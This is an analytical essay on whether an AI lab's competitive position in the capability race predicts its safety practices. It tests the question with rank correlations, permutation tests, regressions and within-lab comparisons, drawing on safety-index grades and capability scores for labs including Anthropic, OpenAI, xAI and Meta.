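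xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without transparency reports. The Midas Project alleges that this broke California law, so a dataset should record the missing reports separately from the alleged violation. FAR.AI also found Grok 4.5 the easiest to misuse of the four models it tested, so in this case the lack of disclosure coincided with weak safeguards.

A lab can disclose a lot about its safety tests and still rush them. OpenAI scored well for disclosure in both the White House study and the institute's summer 2025 index. But the institute was still gathering evidence for that index in April 2025, the month of the report about OpenAI's rushed tests. A study that used only labs' published reports would have recorded OpenAI as careful in the same month that its employees were complaining.

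The length of testing would be a better measure. A researcher could count the days from when testers received a near-final model to the model's release. Better tools can shorten a test without making it worse, so the researcher should also record how many people worked on the testing and which tests they left out. Labs would have to supply most of this information, which brings back the problem of disclosure unless outside testers or regulators can check it.

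Counting incidents avoids that problem but favours labs with few users. If two equally careful labs each cause one serious incident per 10 million users, the one with 500 million users will have 50 incidents and the one with 10 million will have one. Families of people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Google, but the number of lawsuits against each company partly reflects how many people use its chatbot.

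### When the same conduct carries more risk

Weak safeguards do more damage on a stronger model. A simple way to express this is:

expected harm = chance that the safeguards fail × harm the model could then do

Suppose the leading lab's safeguards fail 4% of the time and its model could do 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 4 units. A lab a year behind has safeguards that fail 15% of the time, but its model could do only 20 units of harm, so its expected harm is 3 units. The lagging lab is more careless but less dangerous. If it caught up without changing its safeguards, its expected harm would rise from 3 units to 15.

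Some safety rules apply differently to leading and lagging labs, which makes their conduct harder to compare. The White House promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any already released, so they would never have applied to a lab that stayed behind the frontier. The companies that signed that September promised to apply them to models more powerful than their own best. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent testers to assess a model unless its developer can't find suitable testers or has already shown that the model is comparably safe. A lab whose model is weaker than others already in use may find this easier to show. It could then skip outside testing without breaking the code, and a count of outside tests would wrongly make it look careless.

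Counting government interventions can overstate how much safety risk a leading lab takes. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. A researcher using this measure would count the order against Anthropic, even though it was a response to the model's capabilities and FAR.AI later found the model's safeguards among the strongest it tested.

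To separate carelessness from capability, a researcher could compare labs at the times when their models were equally capable. Frontier models first passed Grok 4.5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2025, so a researcher should compare Grok 4.5's safeguards and testing with those of the leading models from that month, as well as those of Claude Fable 5. The December comparison would still favour xAI, because by July 2026 it could copy defences that other labs had developed and described in public.

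## Can a comparison across labs separate position from funding, size and founding culture?

The simplest test is to compare each lab's position with its safety score. The labs that are ahead are mostly also the safer ones, but labs also differ in funding, size and founding culture, and there are too few labs to separate the effect of position from the effects of these other differences.

### Ranking six labs twice

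The calculation below illustrates the method with public figures and is not a published result. It uses six labs' scores from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index and each lab's smallest recorded lag behind the ECI trend line by early 2026. A negative lag means the lab was ahead of the line.

| Lab | Safety score | Safety rank | Smallest lag (months) | Position rank | Rank difference, squared |
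|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | −1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | −0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 5.0 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 6 | 1.8 | 5 | 1 |

The rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. For *n* labs without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

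The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. Removing Anthropic, one of the six labs, raises it from moderate to almost perfect, at 0.9.

Part of Anthropic's influence comes from mismatched dates. Google DeepMind's smallest lag dates from May 2024 and Meta's from July 2024, but xAI's dates from July 2025, after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 24 June. The smallest lag also measures each lab only at its closest to the leader. By June 2025, Meta's best model was 15 ECI points, or about a year, behind OpenAI's.

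Comparing all the labs on the same day fixes this. The order by ECI score then matches the order by lag. In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, the best models released by 24 June 2025 scored 148.0 (OpenAI), 146.2 (Google DeepMind), 143.1 (Anthropic), 142.0 (DeepSeek), 141.1 (xAI) and 133.0 (Meta). The correlation with safety is now 0.66, and leaving out Anthropic raises it only to 0.70.

The same comparison for 2026 covers all nine graded labs and uses models released by 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for that year's edition. Mistral's score comes from Epoch AI's August table.

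| Lab | Best ECI score by 3 June 2026 | Position rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 158.3 | 2 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 |
| xAI | 154.3 | 5 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 6 | 0.87 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 150.7 | 7 | 0.88 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 8 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 |

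The correlation is 0.92. For the winter 2025 edition, it is 0.67, based on the order of eight labs reported by Fortune (2025) and models released by 1 November 2025. The correlation is positive on all three dates, but its strength varies a lot.

The correlation also depends on how position is measured. Stanford HAI (2026) lists March 2026 scores on Arena, a voting leaderboard, for six of the nine labs, with xAI second and OpenAI fourth. For those six labs, the correlation with the 2026 safety scores is 0.60 using Arena and 0.89 using the ECI.

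### How often would chance do as well?

A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce a correlation. Six safety ranks can be assigned to six labs in 720 ways. In 87 of them the correlation with position is 0.6 or higher, and in another 87 it is −0.6 or lower. The two-sided p-value, which counts both positive and negative correlations, is therefore 174/720, or 0.24. If the ranks were assigned at random, a correlation at least as strong as the first example's would occur about a quarter of the time.

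With only four labs, a comparison can't reach the usual 0.05 significance cutoff, even if ranking the labs by safety risk perfectly matches ranking them by race position. Four labs can be ranked in 24 ways. Only one matches position exactly and only one reverses it exactly, so the p-value can't fall below 2/24, or 0.083. The minimum is 2/120, or 0.017, with five labs and 0.003 with six.

Only 476 of the 362,880 possible orders of nine labs give a correlation at least as strong as the 0.92 for 2026, so the p-value is about 0.001. That makes luck an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but the test doesn't control for any confounders. It shuffles all nine labs together, which assumes that, if position didn't matter, DeepSeek would have been as likely as Anthropic to receive the top safety score. That is hard to believe, because the two labs work under different laws and have different sources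 of money.

### Shuffling only among similar labs

A researcher can remove the effects of region and funding by sorting the labs into groups that share both and shuffling the safety scores only within each group. The nine labs fall into five groups if xAI counts as an independent company, as it was until February 2026.

| Group | Labs | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| American, parent company | Google DeepMind, Meta | 2 |
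| American, own revenue and investors | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | 6 |
| Chinese, parent company | Alibaba | 1 |
| Chinese, no large parent company | Z.ai, DeepSeek | 2 |
| European | Mistral | 1 |

The labs can be ordered within their groups in 24 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is again 0.083. Alibaba and Mistral no longer contribute because each is the only lab in its group. Nine labs make 36 pairs, but only five are now within a group.

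In four of those five pairs, the lab that was ahead in June 2026 also had the better safety score, the exception being OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the 24 orders match position in at least four pairs, and another five match it in at most one, so the p-value is 10/24, or 0.42. Chance would produce a result like this almost half the time, compared with about once in a thousand before the test allowed for region and funding. The grouped test couldn't have reached significance even if all five pairs had matched, so this result doesn't show that position has no effect.

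The four matching pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them compare a lab that answered the institute's 2026 survey with one that didn't: OpenAI with xAI, Anthropic with xAI, and Z.ai with DeepSeek. Some of the difference in these pairs may therefore come from disclosure.

SpaceX owned xAI for the last four months before the evidence deadline. If SpaceX counts as xAI's parent company, xAI moves to the group with Google DeepMind and Meta. One American group still has three labs and the other has two, so there are still 24 possible orders. Four of the five pairs still match, and the p-value remains 0.42.

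The comparisons behind that number differ, though. As an independent company, xAI was 7.0 ECI points behind OpenAI and 4.0 behind Anthropic, both clear differences. As a parent-funded lab, it was 0.8 points behind Google DeepMind and 0.3 behind Meta. Epoch AI's range for xAI's best model, Grok 4.20, is more than 12 points wide, so whether xAI was behind those two labs is close to a guess.

DeepSeek's placement is also doubtful, because the hedge fund it grew out of could count as its parent. Moving DeepSeek into Alibaba's group would leave Z.ai alone and wouldn't change the number of orders. No reasonable grouping by region and funding lowers the floor much, and these groups don't yet account for size or founding culture.

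### Regression has the same problem

The small sample also limits a regression, which estimates several effects at once instead of sorting labs into tiny groups. To explain the nine safety scores by position, funding, size and founding culture, the regression has to estimate a baseline and four effects, which is five numbers from nine observations.

With so few observations, a regression can fit well by accident. Even four variables filled with random numbers would explain half of the variation in safety scores on average. Position would be statistically significant only if its correlation with safety, after controlling for the other three variables, was above 0.81, and very few real effects in social science are that strong.

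The estimate is even less precise if position is correlated with the other variables. If funding, size and culture together predict 80% of the variation in position, the margin of error on position's effect is 2.2 times as wide as it would be if they predicted none of it. The regression can estimate position's effect only from cases where position differs from what the other variables predict, and nine labs provide few such cases.

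Founding culture also has no agreed measure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. A researcher could score founders' public statements about risk, but the institute's safety grades already count such statements, so culture would seem to explain safety partly because both scores include them.

Leaving culture out doesn't solve the problem, because an unmeasured confounder can account for much of a strong correlation. If a perfect measure of culture correlated at 0.9 with both position and safety, holding culture constant would reduce the correlation between position and safety from 0.92 to 0.56, which is not statistically significant with nine labs. Nobody knows whether culture is that strongly correlated with either one.

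### Which factors to hold constant

A causal diagram helps a researcher decide which variables to include. It has an arrow from each cause to each thing that the cause affects. For this question, the main arrows are:

- founding culture → position, and founding culture → safety
- funding source → position, and funding source → safety
- earlier size → position, and earlier size → safety
- position → later size → safety
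- position → safety

The first three lines would link position to safety even if falling behind had no effect on it. The last two show how falling behind could change safety, either by changing the lab's size or more directly, for example when managers shorten tests. A researcher therefore wants to hold culture, funding and earlier size constant but let later size vary.

Size appears twice because it is a confounder before a lab falls behind and a mediator afterwards. A lab that has fallen behind may lose staff, or it may hire heavily, as Meta did in the summer of 2025.

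Size doesn't explain the order of the top three labs. Epoch AI (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of staff, but far fewer than Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had the worst safety score of the three that year, so a larger staff isn't enough to make a lab safer. Size may matter more among the smaller labs, where a lab may have no testing team at all.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when a researcher holds a mediator constant. Four labs start with the same number of staff. Each month behind adds 0.1 points of risk directly. A lab also usually loses 100 staff for each month it is behind, and each loss of 100 staff adds another 0.3 points of risk because the lab can test less.

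| Lab | Months behind | Staff lost | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 500 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 3 |

For a typical lab, falling behind adds 0.4 points of risk a month, as A, B and C show. A researcher who limited the comparison to labs with equal staff would have to compare A with D and would find only 0.1 points a month. That comparison misses three quarters of the effect, the part that works through lost staff.

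The comparison can even get the direction wrong. Lab D must have had some unusual reason for keeping its staff while it was ten months behind. Suppose a rich parent company paid their salaries, and the parent's lawyers insisted on extra tests that cut D's risk from 3 points to 1. Comparing A with D would then suggest that each month behind makes a lab 0.1 points safer. By choosing labs with equal staff, the researcher would have selected a laggard with a cautious parent and attributed the parent's effect to the lab's position.

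Recording a lab's size before it fell behind would avoid this, but that requires deciding when it began to fall behind. Lags change with every release, so two researchers could reasonably choose dates several months apart.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Another approach is to compare two labs that are alike in most ways and differ in one. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are both American and rely on parent companies that earn most of their money from advertising. In June 2025, Google DeepMind's best model was 13.1 ECI points ahead of Meta's. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so this lead was about 11 months. Google DeepMind's safety score was 0.70 points higher, as the hypothesis predicts for two labs with the same type of funding.

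By June 2026, Meta had almost caught up with Google DeepMind, and its best model was only half a point, or about two weeks, behind. Their safety scores still differed by 0.69, just as much as a year earlier, which suggests that something other than position separates them. But Meta released its much stronger model only eight weeks before the evidence deadline, so many of the practices that reviewers graded probably dated from when the lab was far behind.

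Even the order of the two labs changed. Early in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among labs and Google seventh. In November, Google led Meta by 60 points to 44 on the Intelligence Index. If their safety grades stayed the same, the pair would contradict the hypothesis in September and support it in November.

Founding culture is the obvious difference that the pair doesn't control for, since different people founded the two labs. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear who, apart from its executives, could halt a release. Those comments suggest different attitudes to internal criticism, but they don't show whether these came from the founders. Meta also released the weights of its Llama models, while Google keeps its strongest models closed.

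### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are similar in position and funding, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up a company with a stronger emphasis on safety. If founding culture matters, Anthropic should be safer than OpenAI even when it isn't ahead.

In June 2025, Anthropic was 4.9 ECI points behind OpenAI, or about four months, and its safety score was 0.54 points higher. On 3 June 2026, it was still behind, by 3.0 points, and its safety score was still higher, by 0.38 points. Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which reduced the ECI gap to 0.3 points.

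This fits the idea that culture matters and shows that being slightly behind doesn't have to make a lab less safe. Position may still have an effect, because Anthropic might have been even safer if it had been ahead. The ECI may also underrate Anthropic's models, in which case the lab was closer to OpenAI than it appears from these scores.

The two labs' grades differ most in governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C. On risk assessment, which covers testing before release, both have a C+, though OpenAI scores slightly higher. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence that founding aims affect how a lab organises itself than that they affect how thoroughly it tests its models.

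The number of users is another uncontrolled difference. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. Having that many users could by itself lead to a larger number of serious incidents and help explain why OpenAI has a C for current harms and Anthropic a B-. OpenAI also had more computing power, and because it is the older company, more of its original staff have had time to leave.

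The 0.38-point difference between OpenAI and Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much culture could matter elsewhere. A cultural difference of that size would account for more than half of the 0.69-point difference between Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026. But culture may not differ by the same amount in both pairs, and it may not affect an independent lab and a division of a large company equally.

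The number of pairs also limits how small the p-value can be. If position doesn't matter, the lab that is ahead in a pair has an even chance of being the safer one. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 would therefore require at least six pairs, all with the same result, and nine labs can form at most four separate pairs. Matched pairs can reveal explanations that a correlation hides, but these two pairs aren't enough to decide between those explanations.

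### Would more labs help?

The most obvious remedy is a larger sample. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,008.

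However, companies that had already invested in safety may have been more willing to join the forum, or the forum may have encouraged its members to publish more. Four of the six members are among the world's largest technology companies, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Apple is also one of the largest and scored lowest.

Many of the other ten companies are also poor cases for studying race position. Palantir and Salesforce mainly sell software to organisations, so it makes little sense to ask how many months they are behind OpenAI. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the promises seem inappropriate for companies that mostly don't develop models. Adding such companies increases the sample size without adding comparisons between competitors in the same race.

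The choice of index can also change which labs look good. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies. The five that release open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight that don't, both overall and in every part of the index. OpenAI and Google, two leading labs, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, and so did Mistral and xAI, which were well behind. Combining these scores with the institute's safety grades would mix two outcomes, and a difference between groups of labs could then arise because the labs were graded on different indexes.

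A few carefully chosen labs would help much more. Like Z.ai and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are Chinese labs without a large parent company, and both have ECI scores. By June 2026, Moonshot's best model had scored 151.4, more than Z.ai's or DeepSeek's, but the institute didn't grade the company. The institute makes sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so its sample isn't simply the nine most capable companies.

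If the institute graded Moonshot and MiniMax too, their group would have four labs and 24 possible orders instead of two. The total number of orders across all groups would rise from 24 to 288, and the lowest possible p-value would fall from 0.083 to 0.007. The number of pairs within groups would rise from five to ten, but six of those would be pairs of Chinese labs. A significant result would therefore mostly describe Chinese labs and might not hold for American ones.

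### Would counting models instead of labs help?

Models from the same lab share managers, safety staff, funding and founders, so they are not independent cases. Epoch AI's index covers 168 models, which would be enough for almost any statistical test if they were independent. Counting each model as a separate case therefore overstates how much evidence the index provides.

Suppose a researcher took the six labs from June 2025, found ten models for each, and gave every model its lab's safety score and position. The correlation would still be 0.66, because each lab's data would just be repeated ten times. But an ordinary test would treat the 60 models as independent, so the p-value would fall from 0.18 to far below one in a million.

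Real models from one lab aren't exact copies, so each adds some information. When every lab has the same number of models, statisticians estimate how many independent cases they are worth with this formula:

effective cases = total models / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of models per lab and *r* is how similar two models from the same lab are, where 0 means no more alike than models from different labs and 1 means identical. With nine labs, six models each and *r* = 0.5, the 54 models are equivalent to about 15 independent cases. Testing 18 models per lab raises the total to 162 models, but these are equivalent to only 17 independent cases. That number can't exceed 18, however many models per lab the researcher tests.

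All of a lab's models have the same founders, so a comparison of nine labs contains only nine examples of founding culture, however many models the researcher tests.

A single model's score can also misstate its developer's position. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on the ECI, and GPT-5 nano, a smaller version, which scored 140.9. A dataset that treated each model's score as its developer's position would put OpenAI both at the frontier and almost eight months behind it on the same day. Developers release smaller, weaker models because customers want something cheap and fast. If these models also had lighter safeguards because they could do less harm, the dataset would show a link between being behind and taking risks that the race did not cause.

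Measuring a lab's safeguards across many models reduces random error in its safety score. To test whether that score is linked to position, a researcher should then shuffle whole labs, keeping each lab's models together. Six labs have 720 possible orders, however many models each has released.

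## Can changes within a lab over time do better?

Comparing a lab with its own past removes the influence of anything about the lab that stays the same. Anthropic has always had the same founders, so a difference in founders can't explain why it behaved differently from one year to the next. Researchers have much less data on labs than on weightlifting competitions, because the main safety index comes out only about twice a year.

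### An equation for change within a lab

Researchers usually write this kind of comparison as:

safety(*i*, *t*) = lab effect(*i*) + period effect(*t*) + *β* × lag(*i*, *t* − 1) + error(*i*, *t*)

Here *i* is a lab and *t* is a period, such as the half-year before an edition of a safety index. The lab effect is the lab's usual level of safety, whatever its position, and it includes founding culture as long as that doesn't change. The period effect is anything that moves every lab's safety by the same amount, such as stricter graders. The lag is how many months behind the lab was, measured in the previous period because managers can only respond to a position they already know about. The error is everything else.

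The number to estimate is *β*, the change in safety that follows each extra month of lag. The hypothesis that lagging labs take more risk predicts a negative *β*, because the equation measures safety. If *β* is −0.1, a lab that falls five months further behind loses half a point of safety. A positive *β* would mean that labs become more careful when they fall behind, as the runner-up does in the 2013 race model with public positions.

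Suppose lab A goes from two months behind to four, and its safety score falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Lab B goes from four months behind to two, and its score rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The labs' scores differ by about two points, perhaps because of their founders, but this doesn't affect the estimate. In both labs, each extra month of lag goes with a score 0.1 points lower, so *β* is −0.1.

If a closer race makes every lab less careful by the same amount, that change is part of the period effect, so the equation can't test the claim that close races make everyone less safe.

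The lab effect also removes only differences between labs that stay fixed over time. Size and funding can change in any lab, and the culture of Meta's AI lab may have changed when the company rebuilt it under Alexandr Wang in 2025.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic had the most visible change in position. It was 4.9 ECI points behind OpenAI in June 2025. A year later it released Claude Fable 5 and took first place for the first time since June 2024, as ProPakistani reported. Its safety score hardly moved, from 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to 2.66 in the summer 2026 edition. If *β* were −0.1, the four months it gained should have raised its score by about 0.4 points.

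However, the institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. At that cutoff, Anthropic was still publicly 3.0 points behind OpenAI, so a *β* of −0.1 would predict a rise of only 0.16 points. But Anthropic was probably already ahead in private, and its managers may have felt that it was, because their staff had been using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview since February.

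The table compares Anthropic with Meta and xAI. The gaps are in ECI points behind OpenAI, which led on both dates.

| Lab | Gap, June 2025 | Gap, June 2026 | Safety, summer 2025 | Safety, summer 2026 | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| Meta | 15.0 | 6.7 | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 6.9 | 7.0 | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

Meta fits the hypothesis, since it more than halved its gap and its safety score rose. xAI's score almost halved although its gap was about the same on both dates. Fitting a straight line to the three labs' changes gives a *β* of −0.10 per month, converting ECI points to months at 1.18 points a month.

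That result almost disappears when more labs are included. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek also have safety scores and positions for both summers, and adding them shrinks *β* to −0.006. This is mainly because Google DeepMind fell from 1.8 to 6.2 points behind while its safety score rose by 0.25, almost as much as Meta's. Dropping Meta from the six labs makes *β* positive, at about 0.05.

Timing matters just as much, because these estimates compare each safety score with the lab's position at about the same date, while the equation uses its position in the previous period. By 1 November 2025, xAI had released Grok 4 and moved to within 3.4 points of OpenAI in Epoch AI's table. Meta had released nothing better and had fallen further behind, to 17.5 points. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI's safety score fell by 0.52 and Meta's rose by 0.22. With these earlier positions,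 *β* for the three labs is +0.14.

Whether the hypothesis appears to hold therefore depends on how quickly a lab's safety changes after its race position changes, which nobody has measured. It also depends on which labs disclose information, because Meta started answering the institute's survey in 2026 and xAI stopped.

Changes to the index also cause problems, because the period effect would correct for stricter grading of all labs but not for a change that affected some labs more than others. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use to the seven it already had for current harms. If reviewers weighted all nine equally, a lab that earned an F instead of a B on the two new ones would score 0.11 points lower overall, which is more than five times Anthropic's change for the year.

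The panel also went from six reviewers to eight and then to seven. If one of seven reviewers graded a lab a full letter lower than their predecessor would have, the lab's score would fall by about 0.14 points, assuming every reviewer graded every domain.

A steady overall score can also hide changes that cancel out. The Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic's grade for risk assessment from C+ in summer 2025 to B in its winter edition, then lowered it back to C+. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in a 2026 edition in which reviewers also criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause. xAI's overall score fell over the year, but its grade for risk assessment rose from F to D-, so a researcher who looked only at that grade would conclude that xAI had become slightly more careful.

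### After a rival's release

Decisions with known dates, such as how long a lab tested each model, would be better evidence than grades that reviewers assign twice a year. Researchers can analyse such decisions with an event study, which compares what happened shortly before and after a sudden change. Economists use event studies to measure how share prices react to news. A rival's release is a promising event because it can change a lab's position in a day, on a date that the lab didn't choose.

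For example, suppose lab A spent 40 days testing its last model before the rival's release and 30 days testing its next one. Lab B, whose position didn't change, went from 38 days to 35. Testing fell by ten days at A and three at B, so the estimated effect of the rival's release is seven fewer days of testing. Comparing A with B removes the effect of anything that shortened testing at both labs, such as better tools.

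A new frontier model increases the lag of every other lab, so it is hard to find a comparison lab whose lag stays the same. The best available comparison might be between a lab that drops from first to second and one that was already far behind. But their managers could react very differently to the same release, and the study would measure only the difference between their reactions.

Labs do change how long they spend on safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. OpenAI was still at or near the frontier, but it no longer had the long lead that GPT-4 had given it. A close race that makes every lab less careful would explain the shorter reviews at least as well as falling behind would. The reviews also got shorter over about two years, so we can't tell which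 rival's release caused the change, if any did.

Releases also come too close together. The top model changes about every seven weeks, so a window of eight weeks on either side of each release overlaps with the next release's window. The table uses release dates from Epoch AI.

| Date | New top model on the ECI | Eight weeks before to eight weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 23 September to 13 January |
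| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 16 October to 5 February |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 11 December to 2 April |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 8 January to 30 April |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 26 February to 18 June |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 14 April to 4 August |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 Pro but before GPT-5.5 Pro, and inside the windows for both. If Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 unusually briefly, the study would find that GPT-5.4 Pro made Anthropic less careful and GPT-5.5 Pro made it more careful.

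Shorter windows would overlap less, but many would contain no release by the lab under study. Another option is to count only the dates when a different lab took the lead, which leaves 18 November, 11 December and 9 June. The November and December dates are 23 days apart, so only the June window contains no other change of leader.

Even the June window contains other shocks. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. It then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause ten weeks after losing the lead, so a slightly longer window would make it look as if falling behind had made the company more careful.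 But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the new precautions to one unreleased model that broke into another company's systems and another that might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

Rivals' releases influence labs' plans. In September 2026 Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to want a new model. The article is about the timing of the release and doesn't show that Anthropic planned to test the model less.

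### When funding changes

If a lab's funding changes while its position stays the same, researchers can test the rival explanation that funding, not position, determines safety. xAI's merger with SpaceX in February 2026 looks like such a test. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so his beliefs about risk probably stayed the same too.

xAI's safety score then fell from 1.17 to 0.65. But its position wasn't steady, because its gap to the leader grew from 3.4 points in November 2025 to 7.0 in June 2026. The drop could come from the new owner, the wider gap or both. If SpaceX discouraged xAI from answering the institute's survey, the merger could also have lowered the score without making xAI's models any less safe.

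Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 is a cleaner case because Anthropic led the Intelligence Index that month and had no change of owner or leadership. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. People who worry about public shareholders would have expected the company to hurry. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

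This is weak evidence against the idea that going public immediately makes a lab careless. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the listing. Nolan also points to growing criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety, which could have influenced the decision. The listing raised $81 billion, so Anthropic could afford to wait, and pressure from shareholders might show only after a bad quarter.

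A dataset that includes this delay also needs to record what Anthropic delayed. Rojas describes a later start to pretraining, the first main stage of training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delayed release. In his essay, which Johnson quotes, Amodei also says that Anthropic had recently paused some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. These separate decisions affect the lab's measured position at different times.

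### Few labs, however many months

Monthly records would give researchers many more data points, 144 for six labs over two years. But records from the same lab resemble each other, as its models do, so they aren't independent. Statisticians call such a group of related data points a cluster.

The usual correction is to use clustered standard errors, which estimate uncertainty while allowing for similarity within each lab. The method is reliable with dozens of clusters, but with only six or nine labs it usually underestimates the uncertainty, so too many chance results appear significant.

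A simpler approach is to estimate *β* separately for each lab and check whether the estimates have the same sign. If position has no effect, each estimate is as likely to be negative as positive. As with matched pairs, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if there are at least six labs. With six labs, it is 2/64, or 0.03, if all the estimates have the same sign, and 14/64, or 0.22, if one differs. More months of data would make each lab's estimate more precise, but the test would still need at least six labs.

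Even 0.03 is too optimistic, because it depends on the labs being independent. Anthropic's rise to first place pushed OpenAI down to second, and when one lab weakens a safety pledge, others may do the same.

A change at a single lab is even harder to test. One way is to compare xAI's fall in safety score with the changes at labs that had no merger. Of the eight labs in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI had the second-largest fall, after DeepSeek's 0.55 points. A randomly chosen lab would have a two-in-eight chance of ranking first or second, so the p-value is 0.25. The merger may still have contributed to xAI's fall, but the fall isn't unusual enough to show that it did.

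### Does safety affect position?

Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't show whether its position affects its safety or the other way around. Careful testing takes time, so it can put a lab behind. At the frontier's recent pace, Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 1.6 ECI points of progress, twice the lab's 0.8-point lead over OpenAI in August 2026. If rivals don't slow down too, a lab with a lead that small could lose first place by delaying that long. A researcher would then see a careful lab in second place and might conclude that falling behind had made it careful.

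Safety can also help a lab move ahead. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that a reputation for safety may attract customers, business partners and talented staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in believing this, but the claim can be tested. If it is true, good safety practices should come before gains in staff and market position.

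The order of events can help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What changes first | What follows | Link between lag and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind makes a lab careless | Lag grows | Testing gets shorter | Negative |
| Careful testing slows a lab down | Testing gets longer | Lag grows | Positive |
| Safety attracts customers and staff | Safety improves | Lag shrinks, perhaps a year or more later | Negative |

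Anthropic had the highest safety score in summer 2025, when it was about four months behind, and took the lead on the ECI a year later. One would expect this order if safety attracts customers and staff. But Anthropic's computing power also grew almost sixfold over 2025, which could explain its rise even if its reputation for safety had no effect.

Using the previous period's lag, as the equation does, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a lab's position has no effect on its safety. The lab normally scores 2 for safety and is four months behind. In period 2 it tests with extra care and scores 3, but the extra testing leaves it five months behind by the end of that period. In period 3 its safety score returns to 2.

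| Period | Lag in the previous period | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2 |
| 2 | 4 months | 3 |
| 3 | 5 months | 2 |

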